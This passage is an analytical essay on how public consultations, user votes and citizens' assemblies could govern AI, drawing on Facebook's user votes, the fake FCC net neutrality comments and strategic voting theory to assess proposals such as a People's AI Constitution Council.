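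However, an advisory process can encourage exaggeration. Suppose everyone in a consultation wants a model's strictness set at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the company prefers 7 and settles halfway between its own view and the public's average answer. If everyone answers honestly, the result is 6, but if everyone says 3, it is 5. One participant among 1,000 who says 3 instead of 5 moves the result by only a thousandth of a point, so it would take a campaign to make much difference. Advisory status is therefore a better protection against exaggeration in a recruited panel of strangers than in an open consultation on a subject that organised groups care about.

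### Facebook's user votes

Facebook held three votes on its own rules that could have bound the company. Early in 2009, users objected to a change in its terms of use. Facebook withdrew the change and put replacement terms to a vote in April. Under the new terms, Facebook would hold a vote whenever more than 7,000 users commented on a proposed change. The result would be binding only if more than 30% of active users took part.

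| Vote | Votes cast | Result | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009, on new terms | about 666,000 | 74% for the new terms | about 60 million |
| June 2012, on new policies | about 343,000 | 87% for keeping the existing policies | about 270 million |
| December 2012, on new policies that ended user votes | about 669,000 | 88% for keeping the existing policies | about 300 million |

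Turnout in Facebook's votes was below 1% every time. In 2009 Facebook adopted the terms that the majority wanted, which it had also proposed. In 2012 it twice adopted its own proposal against a large majority, and the second of these decisions abolished the votes. In Tech Policy Press, Kevin Frazier blames the failure on low turnout. He is partly right, but people also had very little reason to vote when the quorum was several hundred times the likely turnout.

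Each vote offered only two options, but the quorum meant that a user could still gain by voting strategically. Suppose a vote needs 300 participants to be binding, and 299 other users have voted, 200 for the existing policy and 99 for the new one. If a user who wants the new policy votes for it, turnout reaches 300 and the existing policy wins. If she stays away, the vote isn't binding and the company adopts the new policy. But if 400 others had voted and were evenly split, she would need to vote to get the new policy. She therefore has no dominant strategy, even though there are only two possible outcomes.

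This didn't matter in practice at Facebook, because turnout never came near the quorum. It could matter for an AI developer that promised to follow a vote of its users if enough of them took part. Users who agreed with the developer might do best not to vote, and the tally would then overstate public opposition to the developer. The developer could avoid this by requiring a minimum number of votes in favour of a change instead of a minimum turnout, because an extra vote against the change could then never help it pass.

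Facebook also controlled the options. Users could force a vote by commenting in large numbers, but they had to choose between two texts the company had written. When Facebook proposed to end the votes, it complained that the 7,000-comment rule had encouraged quantity over quality in comments. A threshold that counts comments will probably have this effect on any platform, because a campaign can get thousands of people to paste the same sentence much more easily than to write something thoughtful.

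### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. Anyone could comment online, and the FCC received more than 22 million comments. *Fake Comments*, a 2021 report on an investigation by the New York Attorney General, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

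Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments against net neutrality. It cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment. The firms it hired mostly used real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

The consultation was advisory, not a vote, so the FCC had no duty to follow the majority of comments. It repealed the rules that December. The broadband companies evidently still thought an appearance of public support was worth paying for. So advisory status can deter an individual from voting strategically without deterring an industry with a lot of money at stake. The fake comments also hid what people thought. Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, looked only at comments that weren't form letters or duplicates, and found in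 2018 that 99.7% of about 800,000 opposed the repeal.

None of this is strategic voting in Gibbard's sense. The student who submitted 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality did want it. Gibbard's theorem is about whether each voter has a best action, given a fixed list of voters and a fixed game form. It therefore doesn't cover people who add false names to the list, or an organiser who chooses the options, removes statements or sets the cut-off after seeing the scores.

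Protection against one of these problems may be useless against another. If five voters' favourite values are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, the median rule gives none of them a reason to misreport. But if the voter at 9 opens two more accounts and reports 9 from each, the median rises from 5 to 8. Identity checks would stop this, but they wouldn't improve a bad counting rule. Neither identity checks nor a strategyproof rule would stop a moderator from removing a popular option.

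So far there is much stronger evidence of false identities and agenda control in public processes than of strategic ballots. This may be partly because strategic ballots are harder to detect. An investigator can ask people whether they wrote the comments submitted under their names, but can't look up their true preferences.

### Choosing citizens by lot

Several proposals from 2026 would give decisions about AI to randomly chosen citizens. Their supporters can point to a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, in which Anthropic (2026) found that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that any new system of governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Surveys alone can't meet this need because, as Frazier (2026) points out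 in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, polls give only broad indications of how the public might judge particular proposals.

Frazier's own plan, published in Tech Policy Press, is a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would select three constitutions but not draft any. AI companies and research organisations could submit texts, as could members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would analyse the candidates and test models trained on them. To qualify for federal contracts, a company would have to train its models on one of the three selected constitutions. This condition might be easier to defend in court than a law dictating what constitutions say, which McMullan and Frazier say would raise problems under the First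 Amendment's protection of free speech.

Selection by lot is a good defence against false identities. The organisers draw names from a list of real people and can check who turns up, so nobody gets a second seat by opening a second account. A campaign can't fill the seats with its supporters either, but it can still try to persuade or bribe members once their names are known.

But because the Council is small, each member is more likely to decide the result than a voter in a mass election. Suppose a proposal needs 51 of the Council's 100 votes. A member has about an 8% chance of deciding the result if each of the other 99 is equally likely to vote either way, and about a 5% chance if each is 55% likely to vote in favour. With 1,000 other voters, those chances fall to 2.5% and about 1 in 6,000. Members would also work together for two years, long enough to learn how their colleagues vote and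 to trade favours.

The plan doesn't specify a voting rule, but its three places would give members a reason to vote strategically under many rules. Suppose the candidates are one moderate text, one lenient text and two strict ones. A member likes the moderate text best and the lenient one second. Every company will adopt the lenient text if it gets a place, and the moderate one if it doesn't. The member should therefore vote for the two strict texts, despite liking them less, to try to keep the lenient one out. The problem would be smaller if the Council chose one constitution, but companies would then lose the choice that the plan is meant to give them.

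Drawing lots also protects only the stage where organisers use it. The 100,000 signatures for a public submission would come from an open process, like the comments to the FCC. One student used software to produce 77 times that many comments. The organisers would have to verify signatures as carefully as seats. The people who prepare the training would also influence the agenda, since Frazier expects experts from government and industry to compile the material.

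Other proposals would choose people by lot at the global level. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already argued for this kind of selection in AI policy in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. In September 2026, Landemore (2026) wrote *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. The essay proposed a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and governments, to help slow the most advanced AI development. They compare the race between companies to a stag hunt, in which every hunter would rather help catch the stag but settles for a hare after losing trust in the others. They argue that companies, like the hunters, need assurance more than coercion, and that an independent assembly could help provide that assurance.

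An assembly may find it easier to decide the pace of development than the principles of a model. If members see pace as a single scale from slower to faster, the assembly could use the median rule. But "pace" could also mean the size of training runs, the time between releases or how much of the research AI systems do themselves, and someone might accept larger training runs only if releases were further apart.
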